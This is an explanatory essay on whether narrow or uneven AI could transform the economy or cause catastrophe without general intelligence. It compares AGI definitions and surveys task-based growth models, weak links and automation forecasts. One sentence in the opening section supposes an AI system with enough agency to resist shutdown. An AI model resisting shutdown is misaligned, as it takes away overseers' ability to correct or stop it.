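# Can AI transform or endanger the world without general intelligence?

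## What would count as general intelligence, and what as a transformation or a catastrophe?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single AI system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can. Much of the writing on the future of AI expects AGI to bring economic growth many times faster than today's and a risk of disaster, ranging from the scale of a world war to human extinction. Many less general systems already exist. Some predict the shapes of proteins or play chess better than any person. Others, such as the models behind ChatGPT, write, program and answer questions across most subjects but still fail at some tasks that people find easy. People often misunderstand each other when they discuss whether systems like these could cause such growth or disaster without AGI, because they mean different things by "general", "transform" and "catastrophe".

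*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant machines that could replace a human mind in essentially any operation that needs one. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. The book's criteria were different. They included a degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was built.

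### Four properties behind one word

Gubrud stressed the range of work, Goertzel stressed independence and learning, and later definitions also mix such requirements. Four of them are worth distinguishing. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. Skill is how well it does them, usually compared with people. Learning is the ability to pick up tasks that its training did not cover. Agency is the pursuit of a goal over many steps, with the system choosing its own actions along the way. Such a system is called an agent.

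Real systems have some of these without the others. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's 3D structure from its amino acid sequence better than the best scientists can, but does nothing else. The ChatGPT of 2023 would attempt almost any written task, but did most of them no better than an unskilled person. A car that could drive itself anywhere would show a good deal of agency, but only in one field.

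Different arguments about AI depend on different items in this list. Machines would need breadth and skill to take over most paid work, but they could do it while waiting for instructions at every step. A system would need agency to resist shutdown, and it is much less clear how much breadth it would need.

### Three definitions and the bars they set

The charter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That packs agency, skill and breadth into one line and leaves learning out. At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, went through nine earlier formulations, this one among them, and found two faults with it. Some tasks that take intelligence have no clear price. And a machine may be perfectly able to do a job yet earn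 nothing, because law or custom keeps it out. They preferred to judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it, and to leave physical work aside. They then sorted systems by skill and by breadth at once:

| Level | Skill, compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
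| 2. Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none |

A system must also be able to learn new skills to enter the right-hand column. A separate scale for agency runs from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. Morris and colleagues place most older definitions of AGI at about the Competent level and OpenAI's at Virtuoso, so one person may use the term for a system that performs like a median professional and another for one that performs like a professional in the top 1%.

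Their scheme leaves open the hardest part, which is deciding what tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. They expect that share to be very high, but less than all. The scheme also measures breadth coarsely, as either narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses five grades instead, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes as a correction to that split. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that the choice of tests and any later revision remain tied to Google DeepMind, which builds some of the models that the scheme would classify.

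In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define general intelligence by comparison with a person rather than the job market. An AI is general if it matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results, and made each worth 10% of a total score. A score of 100% would be AGI. They then gave two OpenAI models the corresponding kinds of test.

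| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storage, meaning that neither could durably learn anything from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. The table has no line for agency, although it includes planning under reasoning.

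A plain average lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes this objection, and Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede it, writing that a model scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still be functionally impaired. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to zero because it scored zero on one ability.

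The scores are also out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although stronger models had replaced both. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed something like a successor. It also has ten faculties, including learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They give each system a profile without a total score, and they take a serious weakness in any one faculty as a sign that the system will fail at some ordinary tasks. But the profiles they publish are for hypothetical systems, and they report large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention and social cognition.

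The two groups disagree about what counts as part of a system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools and any other AI it can call on. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a search engine attached to a model as a "contortion" that hides a weak memory. Enough limited parts connected together could therefore make one general system by Burnell and colleagues' standard, though Hendrycks and colleagues might see them as only hiding the lack of one.

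None of this has produced agreement about current models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", but he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and sidestepped the question of whether the company was formally declaring it. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that the word had become a marketing term, and Australian specialists disputed the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set the threshold for AGI at median human skill on most cognitive tasks and judged the year's models superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough".

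### Judging AI by its effects

Ten years earlier Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had proposed a way around the quarrel. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced "transformative AI" for any AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Since that leaves much to judgment, he added three more concrete tests, any one of which would do:

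- AI could perform all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI could do, at a similar cost to human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself become the main driver of the transition.

The jobs test comes close to requiring AGI, but Karnofsky intended the other two to be passable without it. He imagined systems that read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, or that speed up a few important sciences but are limited elsewhere. He counted such cases partly because their benefits and dangers might differ from those of a superhuman general mind and still deserve attention. The other reason was his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty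 years, which relied on there being many routes to it, some of which would not require copying most of what a human brain does.

A drawback of defining transformation by its effects is that nobody can confirm a case until the transition is well under way. The definition also makes transformation without AGI conceivable, but does not show that it is likely.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) thought the comparison with the industrial revolution still too vague, so in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* they divided transformative AI into three grades. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. The middle grade, called simply transformative AI, would change most important aspects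 of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI would also change the trend in measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to this radical grade, which is the term's usual sense.

They thought that surveillance and drone swarms might reach the narrow grade with AI that already existed. For the radical grade, they looked to systems that perform most economically relevant tasks, either as one human-level intelligence or as many separate services. They connect the second possibility with the work of the engineer Eric Drexler. They found no clear evidence that any single technology had ever produced radical change alone. Clusters of technologies had done so, together with social conditions, and they add that AI may be more like a cluster than a single invention. Being useful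 for many tasks doesn't guarantee radical change either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that economists who study general-purpose technologies also expect them to keep improving, spread through the economy and prompt further inventions.

### Numbers for growth and for harm

In economic terms, a radical transformation is explosive growth, meaning growth of roughly 30% a year, about ten times the world economy's recent rate of about 3%. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth, but at 30% it doubles in under three years and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade.

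In some models, growth keeps accelerating past 30% a year. Genewein and colleagues describe hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. If Y is output and t is time in years, ordinary exponential growth follows dY/dt = gY, with a constant rate g. If the rate is instead proportional to output, then dY/dt = aY², and an economy that starts at Y = 1 follows Y = 1/(1 − at), which becomes infinite at t = 1/a. With a = 0.03, the economy begins by growing at 3% a year, reaches 30% in year 30, when it is ten times its original size, and becomes infinite a little more than three years later. No real economy could do that, because friction and physical limits would bend the curve into an S, as Genewein and colleagues note. The practical dispute is therefore over how high the growth rate would climb before those limits slowed it.

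"Catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. A reasonable floor is ten million deaths, roughly the toll of a severe pandemic or a major war. COVID-19 passed it, with about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the World Health Organization's estimate. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, and the Second World War some 70 million or more. An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or the permanent loss of its power over its own future, which need not begin with mass death. A pandemic that killed ten times as many people as the 1918 influenza would still leave more than nine in ten of today's eight billion people alive, so a catastrophe can be far deadlier than any of these and still fall well short of extinction.

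A technology's grade of transformation does not indicate how dangerous it is, since nuclear weapons are in the narrowest grade. Hendrycks and colleagues do not tie danger to their AGI score either. They define a "Pandemic AI", able to engineer and produce a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and a "Cyberwarfare AI", able to carry out complex attacks on power grids or financial systems. Their definitions allow either to arrive before or after AGI, but do not predict which will come first.

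### Three readings of "without general intelligence"

The phrase may refer to one system that is strong in a single field. AlphaFold is the clearest example, since it ranks at the top of the scale for skill and at the bottom for breadth.

It may also refer to many limited systems that together cover most tasks. No such collection exists yet, but Google's AI co-scientist applies the same principle within research. Its separate agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in tournaments, for purposes such as finding new uses for existing drugs. The agents are an imperfect example of limited systems because each is the same general-purpose model, Gemini, assigned a narrow role.

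"AI without general intelligence" may also mean one model that is broad but uneven, or "jagged". GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this unevenness. For each task, the human average is subtracted from the model's score, and the result is divided by the standard deviation among people to give z. Extreme values are capped at, for instance, 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of z across all the tasks. In the paper's worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z of 1.99 on a mathematics contest and −1.02 on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had 2.29 and 0.47, and the index fell to 0.91 because the puzzle score rose more than the mathematics score. Two tasks can only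 illustrate the method, and a model that is equally bad at everything would also have a low index. Still, the example shows that a model which improves on its weak tasks while keeping its strengths will at some point count as AGI and no longer fit this description.

In 2026, AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a machine take wider control of it. Genewein and colleagues list this among the feats of current frontier models, alongside a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. If someone had instead exploited the flaws and caused a catastrophe, people would disagree about whether AI had endangered the world without general intelligence. Those who take "without general intelligence" to mean specialised systems would say it had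 not, because a broad model did the damage. Those who include uneven models would say it had, because no AGI yet existed by Genewein and colleagues' standard. Anyone who dates the "AGI era" from such models would call it a harm done by AGI. If the attack had taken many agents, each doing a small part of the work, the answer would also depend on whether they counted as one system, as Burnell and colleagues' way of testing suggests, or as many.

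## How much can output rise when only some tasks are automated?

AI without general intelligence would automate some of the economy's tasks and leave the rest to people. Economists study this with task-based models, in which output depends on many tasks, each done by people or machines. In these models, the effect of automating some tasks depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another.

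### From Zeira's model to weak links

Joseph Zeira published a simple model of this kind in 1998. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, write it as

Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ

Y is output, each X is the amount of one task done, and A is the general level of technology. The exponents measure how important each task is, and they add up to one. A worker can produce one unit of any task. Once a task can be automated, one unit of capital, such as a machine or a piece of software, can do the same. If the exponents of the automated tasks add up to α, the formula reduces to Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), where K is capital and L is labour.

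If people invest a constant share of output, output per person eventually grows at a rate of g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. The formula divides by 1−α because machines are part of output, so better technology produces more machines, which produce still more output. If g is 1% a year, output per person grows by 1.5% a year when α is one third, by 2% when it is one half and by 10% when it is nine tenths. In this model, partial automation alone can therefore make an economy grow very fast.

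Automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution, so growth should also have sped up in the past. But for most of the twentieth century, the US growth rate and capital's share of income were fairly stable. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explained this by adding new tasks to the model. Researchers can either automate an old task or invent a new one that only people can do at first. If they do both at the same pace, the automated share of tasks stays constant, and so do capital's share of income and the growth rate.

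Aghion and colleagues instead changed the way the tasks combine. They used a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which in the notation of later papers is

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + αₙYₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i and αᵢ is its weight. When the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 1 the function becomes Zeira's. If σ is above 1, enough of one task can replace another entirely. Every task is essential when σ is below 1, and the scarcest tasks limit total output, so economists call them weak links.

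Suppose an economy has two tasks of equal weight, starts with one unit of each, and produces one unit of output. At σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and the function becomes Y = 1/(0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂). With the second task unchanged, ten times as much of the first raises output to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and no amount can raise it above 2. At σ = 1, the same increases would raise output to 3.16 and 10, with no ceiling.

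If the first task instead shrinks to a tenth of its original amount, output at σ = 0.5 falls by 82%, and if it stops altogether, output falls to zero. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because damage to one link can do great harm. Its example is someone who uses an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

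### The Baumol effect

Decades before these models, the economist William Baumol described the consequences of uneven progress in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). He distinguished activities such as manufacturing, where output per hour of work keeps rising, from activities where the work is itself the product. A half-hour performance by a horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce this. Teaching is similar, since people judge its quality partly by class size.

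In Baumol's model, L₁ workers in the stagnant sector produce aL₁, while L₂ workers in the progressive sector produce bL₂e^(rt), so their productivity grows at rate r. Because workers can change sectors, wages in both rise together, also at rate r. The cost per unit stays constant in the progressive sector, where productivity grows as fast as wages, but rises without limit in the stagnant sector, where productivity doesn't grow.

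Buyers may give up the stagnant sector's product as it becomes more expensive. Baumol's example is the large stately house, which had almost disappeared because it took so much labour to run. But if people go on consuming the two sectors' products in the same proportion, more and more workers have to move into the stagnant sector. The economy's growth rate is then r/(1+ke^(rt)), where k is the number of stagnant-sector workers per progressive-sector worker at the start. With r at 3% and workers equally divided at first, growth starts at 1.5% a year. After 73 years, nine in ten workers are in the stagnant sector and growth has fallen to 0.3%.

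The same effect follows from the production function when σ is below one. Task i's share of total costs is αᵢ(Yᵢ/Y)^((σ−1)/σ). The exponent is then negative, so the share falls as the task becomes more plentiful. In the two-task example at σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in the first task reduces its share of costs from 50% to 9%. The task that did not improve makes up the other 91%, and further progress on the first adds little to output.

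Aghion and colleagues used this to explain why growth and capital's share of income were so stable. Capital's share rises as more tasks are automated, but it falls as the tasks machines already do get cheaper. In one of their examples, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth is steady, and capital's share of income levels off at around one third, even though machines eventually do nearly all the tasks.

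### The gain from making some tasks free

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, asked how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed.

The answer takes only a few steps. Raising both sides of the production function to the power (σ−1)/σ turns the right-hand side into a plain sum, with one term for each task. Each term's fraction of the sum equals that task's share of costs. Suppose the tasks that become infinitely productive have a combined cost share of s. Their terms fall to zero, since an infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero. The sum shrinks to 1−s of its former size. Raising it to the power σ/(σ−1) to get back to output gives the factor by which output grows:

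(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When s is small, the gain is roughly s · σ/(1−σ). At σ = 0.5 this equals s, so automating tasks that account for 2% of costs can add about 2% to output, however good machines become at them.

Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2% of US GDP. In their second example, labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. That makes s one third. They also consider a future in which machines do 95% of tasks, but people still have to do jobs such as running a kindergarten class or caring for a patient with dementia overnight. The table shows the factor by which output would grow in each case, assuming in the last one that the automated tasks also make up 95% of costs.

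| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (s = one third) | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| 95% of all tasks (s = 95%) | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. At that value, unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy only 19% larger. (They print 18%, but the formula gives 19%.)

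These gains happen once. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne et al., 2025) compares this sort of technology to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while people were adopting it and then left output at a permanently higher level, with growth back at its old rate. A 19% gain spread over ten years would add about 1.8% a year to growth, and a 3.6-fold gain spread over twenty years would add about 6.6%. But a twentyfold gain in ten years would mean growth of 35% a year, which is above the usual threshold for explosive growth, even though it would last only a decade and people would still be doing 5% of the tasks. Whether partial automation could cause growth that fast depends on σ and on how quickly the machines spread.

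The formula probably understates the gain, because it leaves out any further work by people whose tasks are automated, and many of them would find other jobs. If everyone who had done cognitive work moved into manual work and doubled the amount done, output would rise by 48% instead of 19% at σ = 0.3, and by 100% instead of 50% at σ = 0.5, though the gain would still have a ceiling.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

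Jones and Tonetti also used the task-based model to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. They looked at growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that added labour and capital don't explain. Their data cover US private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017.

In their model, machines and people each have their own productivity at every task, and both can change over time. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes the cheaper option. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself gains the firm nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would have. Productivity growth is therefore

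(improvement of people + other progress) + capital's share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Jones and Tonetti took most of their numbers from government statistics, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the share of tasks that machines do, which they call a "heroic measurement". They had it list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector that existed throughout the period and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals, and they averaged the results. For private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In an average year, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

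Jones and Tonetti also had to assume that firms tend to automate the tasks on which human labour is least productive. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. From this assumption and the data, they calculated that the improvement of people and other progress together contributed at most −0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in private business, and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Capital's share averaged 0.35, and −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 gives roughly the actual productivity growth of 1.2% a year.

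They then imagined that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened. Because of the Baumol effect, the automated tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. It actually reached 42% by 2023.

The size of this result depends on σ. The table shows the smallest percentage of productivity growth that each sector would have lost. The freeze begins in 1950 for private business and agriculture and in 1987 for the others.

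| Sector | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 57 | 87 | 134 |
| Motor vehicles | 48 | 57 | 74 |
| Software | 25 | 50 | 95 |
| Retail trade | 37 | 50 | 73 |
| Agriculture | 22 | 28 | 39 |
| Computers | 14 | 20 | 30 |

A figure above 100 means that productivity would have fallen. The result depends even more on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and hardly any of the 87% remains. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary and have not yet repeated the exercise enough times to give margins of error. They also assume that machines would have improved just as fast if nobody had been able to put them to new uses, which is doubtful because new uses pay for much of the research.

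If the estimate is roughly right, it supports the view that limited systems can raise output substantially. Combine harvesters, welding robots and payroll software each do a narrow range of work, and machines like these account for most of the growth in productivity since 1950. That growth came from automating more tasks, and improving the machines at the same few tasks would have added little.

### Small and large estimates for the next ten years

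AI can be useful without making any task free, and most forecasts for the coming decade assume smaller savings. When savings are small, σ hardly matters. By Hulten's theorem, the productivity gain is approximately the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average saving. Acemoglu (2025; working paper 2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this formula to estimate that AI would raise US productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got almost ten times as much.

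| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of that work where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs where firms use it | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs in that work | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years (all four multiplied) | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The largest disagreement is over how much work AI could affect. The 20% figure comes from a study of tasks that language models could speed up considerably. The 60% figure comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, which is a looser test. It is also a share of tasks, but the formula needs a share of GDP.

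Aghion and Bunel make a stronger case about where AI would be profitable. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which found that replacing people was worthwhile for that share of the suitable tasks at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI will not get any cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs will keep falling by 22% a year, in which case the same study implies a share of about half.

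The savings come from experiments in which people worked with and without AI. Acemoglu averaged the results for customer service and professional writing. He left out a programming experiment with a 56% gain because its task was too narrowly defined, but Aghion and Bunel included it and used a longer-run figure for customer service. All three studies came out in 2023 and tested AI that helped people with particular tasks instead of doing whole jobs.

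Other estimates are nearer to Aghion and Bunel's. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), a review that draws on work by the OECD, gives 0.3 to 0.7 points a year for the United States. The AI company Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points from records of how people use its model Claude, according to *AI Economics* (2026). Even 1.8 extra points would leave growth at around 4% a year, far short of 30%. But these calculations leave out any effect of AI on the pace of research, and Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. If AI did a large share of all work at almost no cost, σ would matter again.

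### How hard is it to replace one task with another?

Several kinds of evidence suggest that σ is below one. Economists who estimate how easily firms can replace labour with capital nearly always find an elasticity below one. One review of the literature put the average at 0.3, and recent studies have found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than these estimates, because the estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks when labour becomes expensive, while σ measures only substitution between tasks.

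Computers' share of income is also good evidence that σ is low. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and the price of computing has collapsed. If firms could easily use computing in place of other things, they would be spending a growing share of their money on it. But computers' share of income in US private business rose from 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. It fell even though firms were handing more tasks to computers, which should have pushed it up.

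The growth record is also consistent with this. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites Jones's comparison that a modern desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, its average rate since 1870.

The main objection is that all of this describes only the substitutes people had found so far. Coey (2025) argues that production functions are not fixed, because when one sector becomes far more productive than another, people have a strong incentive to invent substitutes for what the slower sector makes. Software will never replace a house, but other products may be easier to replace than they look. Baumol conceded something similar in 1967, when he wrote that broadcasts and recordings were close substitutes for live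 performance and had increased productivity "spectacularly". The quintet still needs two and a half hours of labour, but millions of people can now listen to one performance.

Firms can also reorganise their work, but this takes time. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with one central shaft driving rows of similar machines. From the 1910s, small electric motors let each machine run independently, so factories could arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line. Productivity gains from electricity arrived about thirty years after its invention. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year between 1899 and 1913, by 3.1% between 1921 and 1932, and by only 1.4% in the years after that. Reorganisation therefore raised growth by 1.3 percentage points a year, but only temporarily, even though electricity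 was one of the most important technologies in history.

Jones and Tonetti partly allow for this. In their model, ploughing with an ox and ploughing with a satellite-guided tractor are two procedures for the same task, so a better method counts as higher productivity at that task and σ stays the same. This approach works less well when a new method makes a task unnecessary, as a recording does for someone who would otherwise have hired musicians.

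In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to different views of weak links. The exact value of σ matters almost as much as whether it is below one. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* used σ = 0.5 as the main case, but their March paper used 0.3. With that change alone, free cognitive work raises output by 19% instead of 50%. If several decades of new products and reorganised firms raised σ to 0.75, the gain would be 238%.

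A single σ for the whole economy also averages over large differences between products. People can replace a concert with a recording, or a business trip with a video call, much more easily than they can replace food, housing or nursing care. As entertainment and office work became almost free, spending would shift towards things with no good substitute, which would increasingly determine the overall σ. It is therefore likely to be below one even in the long run, though perhaps not as low as 0.3. If σ is below one, the gain from automation has an upper limit as long as there are tasks that machines cannot do.

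## Does explosive growth need every task to be automated?

Making a fixed set of tasks free raises output once. For output to keep growing fast, machines must keep taking over new tasks, so long-run growth depends on how many tasks they eventually take over and how quickly. Jones and Tonetti studied this by extending their task-based model so that a fixed share of output pays for research, and the resulting ideas make machines better at the tasks they can do. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and therefore spending on research.

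### Three ways automation could end

Machines may never learn to do some tasks. Once they do everything else almost for free, output depends only on the tasks left to people, and income per person grows only as fast as people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5% a year, a quarter of the usual US growth rate. Growth would speed up while machines were taking over the other tasks, then fall below its present level.

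Alternatively, machines may eventually take over the last task. Output then no longer depends on labour, and the production function becomes Y = BK, where K is capital and B is its productivity. Doubling the number of machines now doubles output, whereas in an economy that needs workers, each extra machine adds less than the one before because there are fewer workers per machine. Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20% of output and that 5% of capital wears out each year. If B is 0.4, about the present ratio of output to capital, capital grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. It grows by 11% a year if B is 0.8 and by 30% if B is 1.75. Since research keeps raising B, growth accelerates without limit.

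Between these two cases, people's share of tasks may shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth may or may not explode, depending on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when total output rises by 1%. The extra output pays for research, which improves the machines, and some of what they produce goes into building more machines. If the population grows at a rate of n, output per person eventually grows at

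Φn / (1 − Φ)

because each round of growth sets off another that is Φ times as large. With n at 1% a year, growth is 1% when Φ is 0.5 and 9% when Φ is 0.9. If Φ is above one, every round is larger than the last, and growth explodes even with a constant population.

An explosion therefore doesn't strictly require machines to do everything. It does require the human share of tasks to shrink quickly. As machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks and relieve those bottlenecks. In the model, when capital's share of income is steady and there is no other source of progress, output per person grows at

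(improvement of people) + x/(1 − σ)

Here x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires x to be about 21%, twelve times the average since 1950. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. With x at 21%, they would do 1% of tasks fourteen years later, and output per person would have risen about seventyfold. So growth could be explosive for more than a decade while people still did essential work.

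### Slow and fast simulations

Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. In the slower one, AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the faster one, machines in every sector improve as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. The table shows the results from the March 2026 version of their paper.

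| | AI continues past patterns | Every sector improves as computers did |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income compared with a constant 2% trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| If machines eventually do every task | growth explodes after 2100 | growth explodes before 2060 |

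With Φ at 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19% a year even if people always had to do some of the work, but it would rise so slowly that little of the increase would come this century. With Φ at about 2, an explosion still takes around 40 years because most of the weak links must be automated first, and growth would pass 30% a year only in the 2050s. If people must always do 3% of tasks, income never becomes infinite in either simulation.

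Slightly faster automation would also push the slower simulation past the threshold for explosive growth, Φ = 1. Jones and Tonetti approximate Φ at σ = 0.3 as (0.5% + 1.43x) divided by the economy's 3% growth rate, where x is the annual rate of automation. Φ reaches one when x is 1.75%, and they estimate the historical rate at 1.7%. Their estimates of past automation are too rough to show whether the economy is above or below the threshold.

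Future growth statistics may not settle the question soon either. In the slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task, all but 3%, or a share that keeps approaching 100%. The limit on automation has no visible effect until the economy gets close to it. A long period of modest growth is therefore poor evidence against a later explosion, and faster growth would be poor evidence that machines will one day do every task.

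The faster simulation begins in 2020 with growth at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it is better to read its dates as years since a break with the past. Messer (2026) points out in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the productivity statistics do not yet show an AI boom.

The numbers have changed from draft to draft. Jones and Tonetti put the advantage of machines over people at 5 percentage points a year or more in February, and at 3 or more in March. In slides Jones presented in May, growth reaches 13.0% in the faster simulation, compared with 9.6% in the March paper. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates the 13% to 2040 and gives the elasticity in that draft as 0.2, which on its own would have slowed growth. Jones and Tonetti released another version as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in November 2026, still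 subtitled *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*.

Jones expects the future to fall between "business as usual" and a dramatic acceleration. In an essay that 冷眸 (2026) published in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来*, he writes that growth might exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. According to the accompanying note, Jones has worked for Anthropic since June 2026, and the company approached him after the essay was in proof.

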